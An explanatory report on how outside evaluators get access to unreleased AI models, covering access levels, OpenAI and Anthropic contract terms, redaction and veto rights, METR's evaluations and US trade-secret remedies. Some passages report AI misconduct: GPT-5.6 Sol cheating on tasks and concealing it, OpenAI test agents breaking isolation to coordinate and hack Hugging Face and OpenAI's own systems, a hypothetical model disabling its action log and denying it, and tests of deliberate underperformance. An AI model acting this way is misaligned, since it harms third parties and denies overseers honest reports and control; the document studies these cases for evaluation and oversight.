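# Contracts, courts and reputation behind outside access to AI models, and whether states have equivalents

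## What is structured access, and who gets to test unreleased AI models?

Structured access lets outsiders use or study an AI model under the developer's controls, without receiving a copy of it. Usually the outsider sends requests over the internet to a model running on the developer's machines and receives its answers, sometimes with information about what happened inside the model. The developer keeps the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, train away its safeguards and pass it on.

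A small group of outsiders has pre-deployment access to AI models, meaning access before the developer releases them. They test, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives its users. An outside evaluator is a person or organisation, not part of the developer, that tests or studies its models. A government evaluator is a state body that does the same work. Developers invite outside evaluators in partly because their results make a company's safety claims more believable to governments and customers, and partly because in-house teams have blind spots, especially under commercial pressure, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

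### What each side has to fear

The worst outcome for a developer is losing the model's weights, and something close to that has happened. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had given the researchers the files themselves, which structured access avoids doing.

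Giving outsiders access to a model carries risks even if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list several in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An evaluator who sees the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can infer details of its size and architecture. One who tests the safeguards learns which attacks work. Evaluators who serve several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. If word of a model's capabilities gets out before its release, competitors have more time to respond. The findings may also embarrass the developer.

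The public record contains very little evidence of evaluators betraying developers. Charnock and colleagues think a leak by an evaluator is unlikely. Hurel and colleagues, who worked with 39 experts and had financial or other support from Google, concede that some of the threats they list are hypothetical. Many of their examples come from outside evaluation, such as a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets. The Meta leak is the closest case. The record may be short because companies disclose few incidents of any kind, or because existing protections work.

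The outsider has different worries, starting with the model itself. Filters and refusal training can hide what a model is able to do, so an evaluator who tests it with every safeguard on may report a low level of danger that reflects only the safeguards. The developer might also change the model between the test and the release, which is hard to detect over an internet connection.

A second worry is that testing exposes the test questions to the developer. Every prompt passes through the developer's servers, and if the developer keeps the prompts, it could train its next model on them, deliberately or through carelessness. That model's score would then partly measure its memory of the questions. A good test can take months to build, and it loses much of its value once the developer has seen it.

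Finally, the developer may suppress the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that access to non-public information is governed by bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees and under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Readers of a published assessment can seldom tell whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Several of these authors work for evaluators, so they have an interest in better terms for evaluators, but some of them have probably also read such contracts.

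The developer therefore wants to learn what the outsider found while revealing as little of the model as possible, and the outsider wants to examine the model but disclose as little as possible about the test. Deeper access helps the outsider examine the model but reveals more of what the developer wants to keep secret.

### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues split access into three aspects: model access, model information and time.

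Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the model's responses, sometimes including the reasoning it writes before its answer. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities of each next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). White-box access lets the evaluator see the activations (the intermediate values the model computes while processing a prompt) and the gradients (how much the output would shift if each weight changed slightly).

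Evaluators care about this difference because black-box testing can miss rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that particular answer is without waiting for it to appear. The same probabilities help outsiders reverse-engineer the model's architecture, so a developer who shares them with evaluators takes on some of that risk.

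Model information is what the developer tells the evaluator about training data, the set-up in which the model will run, internal test results and safeguards. The least detailed disclosure of internal results is a yes-or-no statement. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

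An evaluator with three weeks or less mostly has to reuse existing tests and finds mostly obvious problems. With more time, the evaluator can write new tests and repeat the ones that failed, but a longer evaluation also takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch.

From these aspects Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

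| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read outputs and reasoning text, test versions without safety training, switch filters off | Broad facts about training data, the model's standing instructions, how its safeguards perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune on custom data, read next-word probabilities, see how the safety filters respond | Also tool settings and the detailed methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days |
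| AL3 | Also read and alter activations, use gradients, inspect the filters directly | Also a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators often get much less. The evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. That is too little time to meet even the lowest access level. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

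Access is also uneven in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government evaluators details of their safeguards that belong near the top of the table, but have given them little time. This makes the access less useful, because an evaluator with five days cannot make much use of extensive documentation.

Hurel and colleagues borrow the same three labels but count reading the weights as part of the top level, AL3. Charnock and colleagues instead expect developers to limit the risk by providing access through an interface that leaves the weights on the developers' own servers, or by having evaluators come on site. This difference matters because someone who can read all the weights can generally copy them, and the arrangement is then no longer structured access unless something like a secure enclave (a sealed part of a computer whose contents its owner cannot read) prevents copying.

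### Who has access now

Well-known private evaluators include METR, which measures how much substantial work a model can carry out; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend; and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity tests. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on auditing developers' safety and security. Academics have no established role. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessment still relies on public information and on products anyone can use. Company policies differ widely, and some developers give outsiders almost no access to non-public models.

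Governments have more formal arrangements. The US government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving it access to new models before and after release, according to the Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which directly addresses the worry about weakened models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

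These terms can change with politics. CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the current administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had drawn CAISSI officials into reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A developer deciding what to show a government evaluator has to consider who else in that government will see it.

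Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, dates from November 2023 and assessed 30 models in its first two years. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it what the institute calls in-depth access, including non-public tools and safeguard details. It also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* presents as the next step after two years that included model testing. The UK's voluntary memorandum with Anthropic also runs through the institute, but by DIGIT's account it is largely about using Claude in public services rather than testing models.

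Very little of this access is legally required. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Goodwill may not be enough when another government objects. The White House asked American developers to withhold unreleased models from the institute but has since dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

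American arrangements are voluntary too. NIST describes CAISI's agreements with developers as voluntary, and an executive order in the spring of 2026 created a review window for the most cyber-capable models but no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

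The EU comes closest to an exception. Its AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and companies that sign the code of practice commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information and time. But the code doesn't define "appropriate" access, so developers still have considerable discretion.

### Four supports for a promise

The law mostly does not force developers to give outsiders access to their models, so their willingness to do so depends mainly on nondisclosure agreements, prepublication review, courts that can enforce agreements, and repeated dealings. A hypothetical case shows where each one matters.

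A developer a month from launching a model contacts a small nonprofit that tests whether models can break into computer networks. It chooses this group because the group tested an earlier model and nothing leaked. Their relationship is an example of repeated dealings, in which each side behaves well now because it wants the next deal. Before anyone shares anything, the nonprofit signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the recipient of confidential information to reveal or misuse it.

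Testing lasts eight days. On the sixth, a tester finds a prompt that reliably makes the model write working attack code. A criminal would pay for that prompt, but the NDA forbids selling it, and the developer can enforce the ban in court because the nonprofit has an office and a bank account within a judge's reach. The draft report then goes to the developer for prepublication review, the right to see findings before publication and to comment, redact or refuse. The developer reasonably asks the nonprofit to remove the prompt. It also asks for a softer conclusion, which may not be reasonable. Repeated dealings again help the two settle on a text, because the nonprofit wants to test the next model and the developer wants to keep citing an evaluator people believe. The report is then published.

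Without these supports, the nonprofit's promise would depend on its conscience. Suppose selling the prompt would bring in g, the chance of getting caught is q, and getting caught would cost L. An evaluator who cares only about money does better by keeping the promise when q × L is greater than g. If the prompt would sell for $200,000 and the chance of getting caught is one half, the penalty has to exceed $400,000. With no penalty, any gain is enough to tempt a dishonest evaluator.

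The supports affect different parts of this sum. An NDA defines what counts as a breach, but a breach carries no penalty until someone enforces the agreement. L can come from the courts or from the loss of future invitations. Prepublication review catches a disclosure before it happens. Among technical controls, logging an evaluator's actions raises q, and keeping the weights on the developer's servers reduces the potential gain.

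The same calculation is less favorable for the evaluator. An outsider can barely check a developer's promise to supply the real model and leave the test questions alone, so q, the chance of detection, is small and even a heavy penalty may deter little. OpenAI gave METR this sort of assurance about its internal results, which METR could not see. The assurance's credibility depended on what OpenAI stood to lose if it later proved false, multiplied by the chance that anyone would find out.

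## What does an outside evaluator sign?

The appendix to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from the company's agreements with organisations that test its models before release. These excerpts are the fullest public look at a contract between an AI developer and an outside evaluator.

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative. They appear to come from at least two agreements, since the evaluator is called the "Supplier" in some passages and the "Receiving Party" or a "Researcher" in others. A given evaluator may have agreed to only some of these terms.

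### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

The definition of confidential information begins with anything about OpenAI's business, finances, products, technology or research that the evaluator learns through the work. This includes training methods that a competitor would like to copy, but it also includes bad news. If an engineer mentions that an internal safety test failed, the failure is just as confidential, because the definition depends on how the evaluator got the information, not on whether anyone has a good reason to hide it.

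The outputs of unreleased models are confidential too, which helps stop rivals from training their own models on them. But the outputs are also the evaluator's evidence. An evaluator who finds that a model deceives its users can prove it only with the model's answers, which OpenAI controls.

This restriction loosens at launch. A model counts as non-public only if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. However, the definition includes unreleased "versions and snapshots", which evaluators often need to test. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and access to the model's raw reasoning. Launching the final model does not make the railfree version public, so under this wording the railfree outputs would stay confidential.

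The evaluator's own work product is also confidential. The excerpts don't define the term, but it normally means whatever a contractor produces on the job, which here would include notes, scores and draft reports. Either the evaluator keeps the right to use this work for non-commercial research, teaching and publication, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, which suggests that OpenAI owns the work under some agreements.

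When a company hires an expert to write a test for its internal use, the company normally owns the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists writing such tests as one of three jobs for outside assessors in its guidance on third-party assessments. The other two are confirming that a developer's own tests support its conclusions and testing a model by independent methods. An outsider who does either of those is checking the developer, so it is odd for the developer to control the outsider's notes.

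The contract exempts information that the evaluator can show it already had, so test questions written before the engagement should stay free of restrictions, but those written during it may count as work product.

The terms of the agreement are themselves confidential. This helps OpenAI in negotiations, because one evaluator can't ask for the deal another got. It also means an evaluator who has accepted a developer's veto needs the developer's permission to tell readers about it. OpenAI has allowed this in several cases, and readers know about its veto largely because METR wrote about it.

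The evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The excerpts contain no list of acceptable reasons for refusing, no deadline for a reply and no appeal. If OpenAI never answers, the evaluator can't publish. The requirement covers "any publication or disclosure", so it seems to apply to a private briefing for a government official as well as a public report.

One excerpt makes an exception for non-commercial research based on the version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available. An evaluator whose finding OpenAI blocked could wait for the launch, repeat the test as an ordinary customer and publish the new result. If the finding can be reproduced on the public product, the contract only delays its publication. The delay still matters, because the point of pre-deployment access is to allow a warning before release. A customer also can't repeat a test that needed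 the safeguards switched off.

The same excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after each disclosure, except for trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An evaluator who learned of a failed safety test in March 2026 could speak about it in March 2028, unless it still qualified as a trade secret. Few people may care by then, because two years can span several generations of models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a report on GPT-4o from August 2024 and one on GPT-5.6 Sol from June 2026. The approval clause has no end date, so it is also unclear whether an evaluator bound by both excerpts would still need written approval after the two years.

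Finally, the evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires. It must first make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's restriction on who may see the material), and it must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The exception covers only compelled disclosure, such as a response to a subpoena, so it does not protect an evaluator who is alarmed and chooses to call a regulator. Protection for a voluntary warning would have to come from legislation or from parts of the contract that OpenAI has not published.

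The contract also requires the evaluator to do everything reasonably necessary to keep the secrets safe. For example, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates* page. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

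### Accuracy checks, redactions and vetoes

People use "review" for at least three different rights. In an accuracy check, the developer reads the draft and points out mistakes, but the evaluator decides what to change. With a right of redaction, the developer can remove confidential passages, and the evaluator can publish the rest. With a veto, the developer can stop publication altogether.

Suppose an evaluator runs an unreleased model through 200 trials. In 12 of them (6%), the model switches off the log of its actions and then denies it. An engineer at the company tells the evaluator that the same thing happened in internal use a month earlier. In a draft report, the evaluator gives the 6% figure, quotes the denials, mentions the earlier episode and recommends delaying the launch.

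In an accuracy check, the developer points out that a fault in the test set-up, not the model, switched off the log in four of the 12 trials. The evaluator confirms this and corrects the figure to eight in 200, or 4%. The developer also calls the recommendation excessive, but the evaluator keeps it after considering the objection. Readers get the whole finding, and it is more accurate than in the draft.

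If the developer has a right of redaction, it deletes the engineer's remark and cuts most of the quotations because they show how the model reasons. The 4% figure and the recommendation stay in the report, but readers no longer learn that the developer already knew about the problem, which may be the most damaging part. If the evaluator can mark the gap, readers at least know that something is missing.

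A developer with a veto can withhold approval of the report and launch anyway, and the public may never hear that anyone ran the test. The more common danger is probably that the developer hints it would approve a report that recommended "further monitoring" instead of a delay. An evaluator who prefers a soft report to none may agree. The report would then look independent, which could mislead readers more than having no report.

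A broad right of redaction can amount to a veto. The 4% figure in the example comes from the outputs of an unreleased model, so under OpenAI's definition it is confidential until launch. A developer that could redact everything confidential could therefore remove all the results. How much a right of redaction restricts the evaluator depends on how broadly the contract defines confidential information and on who decides whether a given sentence meets the definition.

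OpenAI's written terms give it a veto, at least over anything that rests on non-public information. OpenAI describes the purpose of its review more modestly, as ensuring confidentiality and factual accuracy. An accuracy check without a veto exists elsewhere. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR sent the participating companies a draft of the report a week before publication as a notice, not a request for approval.

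### METR's evaluations of OpenAI models

In a "note on independence" in its reports on OpenAI's models, METR states that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of the post. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR added that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential matter and intellectual property, and would not judge conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information.

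An informal understanding is somewhat useful while both sides want to keep working together, but it would be much less useful in a serious dispute, when OpenAI's lawyers could point to the written contract.

Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from the earlier GPT-5 report in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August 2025, and details and exact wording from its "assurance checklist" of questions that OpenAI had answered about the model. Sato said none of this affected the report's conclusions or tone.

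The Codex-Max report shows what readers lose through this kind of redaction. METR wanted an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. It measured capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Its extrapolation gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it chose 20 hours as a cautious ceiling. In the table of OpenAI's assurances, the entry supporting this ceiling discloses only that OpenAI had shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions. METR believed that the information justified the ceiling, but it had not independently verified OpenAI's assurances. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement of information that neither they nor METR had verified.

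The terms were the same for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI approved an unflattering report. METR wrote that it had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour. The cheating was frequent enough to spoil the main measurement, the model's time horizon, which METR estimated at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

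This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI does not use its review to remove every embarrassing result. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI would treat a finding that threatened a launch. METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous enough to threaten a launch, and it found the misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because its detection suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked.

### The Hugging Face investigation

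In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI then invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, was on contract to it.

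The investigators had unusually deep access for outside evaluators. OpenAI planned to host them on its premises for two days. After they asked how it had assembled the data and about gaps in what they had seen, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

The scope was much narrower. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore describe the reasoning that led the agents to attack, but they could not examine the training that may have made the agents inclined to do it.

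For those other matters the public has to rely on OpenAI. Its 37-page report covers events before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the outside investigators did not see that report before publication and were not assigned to confirm it. Others cannot easily repeat the work either. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so the contractual freedom to publish tests of public models does not cover it.

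OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general. It could redact any other non-public information, which covered nearly everything they had seen. In practice it removed some quantities and part of one agent's name, and limited verbatim quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30. The private version for OpenAI had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

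They also included a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, saying that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. This is useful because an evaluator who can't reveal what the developer removed can still reveal whether it mattered. A developer that removes something important has to accept a worse statement at the top of the report.

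The statement does not cover softer kinds of influence. Wijk and colleagues changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also wrote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, but their admission shows that a report can meet every term of a contract and still be influenced by the developer.

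Money mattered less here, as the investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. METR's policy is to decline such payment.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has replaced its right to veto outside reviews with a limited right to redact them. The older terms applied to METR's review of one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which describes the dangers its models pose. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a point of methodology but kept its conclusions.

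Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now has "employee-like" access to the company and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

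| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, METR's model evaluations, 2025–26 | Yes, where conclusions depend on non-public information | Confidential matter, by informal understanding |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | No separate veto disclosed | Any non-public information, except a general account of scope and terms |
| Anthropic, older terms | Yes | Anything |
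| Anthropic, terms announced in October 2026 | No | Matter within agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them |

On paper, Anthropic's new terms are the best of these for an evaluator, but they let the company judge its own claims of secrecy. An earlier exercise suggests that a right of redaction is harder to misuse when an outsider reads the hidden text and can tell the public whether the stated reason is honest. When Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 with five passages blacked out, METR (2026) read the full text and commented on each redaction. It accepted "intellectual property protection" as a fair label for most of them, but pointed out that one passage with that label contained only commercially sensitive information. It thought that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and added little to public understanding of the risk,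 though it had a reservation about one of them.

Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also taken part in METR's pilot risk assessments, but they do not appear to have published contract terms in comparable detail. "Our approach to working with AI companies" sets out METR's principles for projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept large amounts of free model use. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. The day before the investigators first arrived at OpenAI, METR also published proposals on what outside investigations of AI incidents should examine, what access they might need and how they should share their findings.

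### How much control do developers need?

Developers have a good case for some review. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show evaluators the material and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR, which has more reason than most to object to review, calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures.

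Confidential access also lets outsiders make findings they could not make otherwise. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when it believed that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of those samples that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this result as a reason to interpret the score cautiously. In the same document, OpenAI asks evaluators to report their methods, budgets and validity checks in detail, subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns".

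Contact with the developer can make a report more accurate, too. During the Codex-Max evaluation, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the model being tested and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

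None of this requires a veto, because an accuracy check would catch the mistakes and narrow redactions would protect the secrets. The best argument for a veto is probably that a developer can't foresee every kind of secret an evaluator might find, and will share more if it can block publication. Anthropic's new terms are a test of that argument, since the company gave up its veto and deepened access at the same time.

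Critics object to more than the veto. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash, and wanted the law to require this if companies won't offer it. The comparison is fair about scope, because a crash investigator would struggle to explain a crash if the airline could put maintenance records off limits.

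Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face report. She argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" much. Companies don't make standardised claims that someone could check, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. If she is right, redaction does more harm in AI than in a field such as accounting, where a reader can rely on an auditor's bare conclusion because the auditor applied known rules. In AI safety the reader needs the evidence, which confidentiality clauses tend to remove.

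A dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates her point. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR had read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public learned of the difference only because an outsider had seen both versions and could write about it, but most of the evidence stayed private.

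Even with better publication terms, the developer would still control access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. An evaluator that is completely free to publish one report may still worry that the developer won't let it write another.

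## What can a court do if a promise is broken?

An American court can order an evaluator to stop disclosing a secret, return the files and pay for the harm. How well those orders work depends on how far the secret has spread, how much money the evaluator has and which country it keeps that money in.

Suppose a tester at a nonprofit in San Francisco spends a week with an unreleased model. She learns part of how the developer trained it and finds a prompt that defeats its safeguards. She sells her notes on both to an engineer at a rival company for $200,000. Two weeks later, the developer notices in its logs that she downloaded far more than she needed.

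### From the first letter to the verdict

The developer's lawyers would probably first demand the notes back. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this in August 2025 after a routine review of security logs led it to accuse one of its researchers, Xuechen Li, of taking secrets. According to the allegations reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, Li confessed within days and handed over his devices. But he had changed the password of an account that held downloaded secrets, and xAI found other accounts he had not disclosed. xAI sued him later that month.

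The first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is breach of Li's confidentiality agreement, and the developer in the example would also start with the contract. Under California law, it must prove that a contract existed, that it did what it had agreed to do, that the other party broke the contract and that the breach caused harm. A signed NDA makes most of this easy to prove. The harm is harder to value in money, and contract damages normally compensate for a loss without punishing anyone. The developer can also bring this claim only against those who signed, which includes the nonprofit and perhaps the tester, but not the rival.

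The second claim would be theft of trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (18 U.S.C. § 1836) lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate commerce. The developer must prove that the information was a valuable secret it took reasonable steps to protect, and that someone misappropriated it, for example by disclosing it in breach of a duty of confidence. The training method should qualify as a trade secret. The prompt is less certain to qualify, because the tester discovered it herself and any customer might find it after launch.

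Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), an individual isn't liable under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This gives an evaluator who wants to call a regulator some protection beyond OpenAI's published terms. However, a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. The immunity is also written for trade-secret claims, so the developer might still sue for breach of contract.

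In the first days the developer would care more about an injunction than about money. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. It lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. To get a preliminary injunction, which can last until trial, the developer must show that it will probably win, that without the order it would probably suffer harm that money can't repair, that the balance of hardship favours it and that the order serves the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). In extraordinary cases the trade-secrets act also lets a judge order the notes seized without warning. A tester who defies an order can go to jail for contempt of court.

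If the developer wins at trial, it can recover its actual loss plus any of the defendants' gains not already counted in that loss. The court can instead award a reasonable royalty. For wilful and malicious theft, it can add up to twice the damages, so a proven loss of $10 million could lead to a judgment of $30 million, plus legal fees.

The developer can also report the tester to the FBI, but prosecutors decide whether to charge her. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 (18 U.S.C. §§ 1831–1832), stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors used both provisions against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. They must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in a civil suit.

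The developer would have the most trouble with a claim against the rival. It must show that the rival acquired, disclosed or used the secret, and knew or had reason to know that it was stolen. Claims Journal's *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reports that in September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to obtain source code and know-how about launching data centres. A judge dismissed the trade-secret claims because xAI had not connected OpenAI's own conduct to what the former employees allegedly took. A law firm's commentary, Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, points out that if xAI had made that connection, it would then have had to show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped something inside OpenAI's models. That might have been harder, since xAI might have had to show it before it could demand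 any internal documents.

### What a judgment cannot repair

An injunction can't restore secrecy once a secret is public. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Published Avian AI Software Worth $1.5 Billion, Suit Says* (2025) describes a suit in which Avian Data alleges that Nvidia saw its algorithm under an NDA, while appearing to consider buying the company, and then published the algorithm. Avian estimates that this destroyed $1.5 billion of value. If the allegation is true, Avian can only ask for money.

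American courts are also reluctant to stop people who merely publish a leak. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to bar a website owner from posting Ford's internal documents, because the order would have been a prior restraint on speech. If a tester gave her notes to a journalist, the developer might therefore have a good claim against the tester but be unable to stop the notes from being published.

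Nvidia could at least pay if it lost, but a small nonprofit could not. Economists and lawyers call a defendant with too few assets to cover the harm "judgment-proof", and a dishonest evaluator in that position has less reason to keep a promise. Suppose a leak would cost the developer $500 million, the nonprofit has $4 million, a buyer offers $3 million for the secret, and the chance of getting caught and losing in court is one half. If the nonprofit could pay in full, its expected penalty would be $250 million. But it can lose only its $4 million, even if the NDA sets a billion-dollar penalty, so its expected penalty is $2 million, less than the buyer's offer.

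The threat of prison, a contempt ruling or a lost career can still deter the people involved. But the developer can't count on a court to compensate it fully, which is a reason to limit what an evaluator can copy.

### Where the evaluator is matters more than what it signed

Suppose three evaluators sign identical NDAs with an American developer. One is in San Francisco, one in London and one in Beijing, and none has staff or property outside its own country. All three leak the same secret, and the developer wins the same judgment against each in California.

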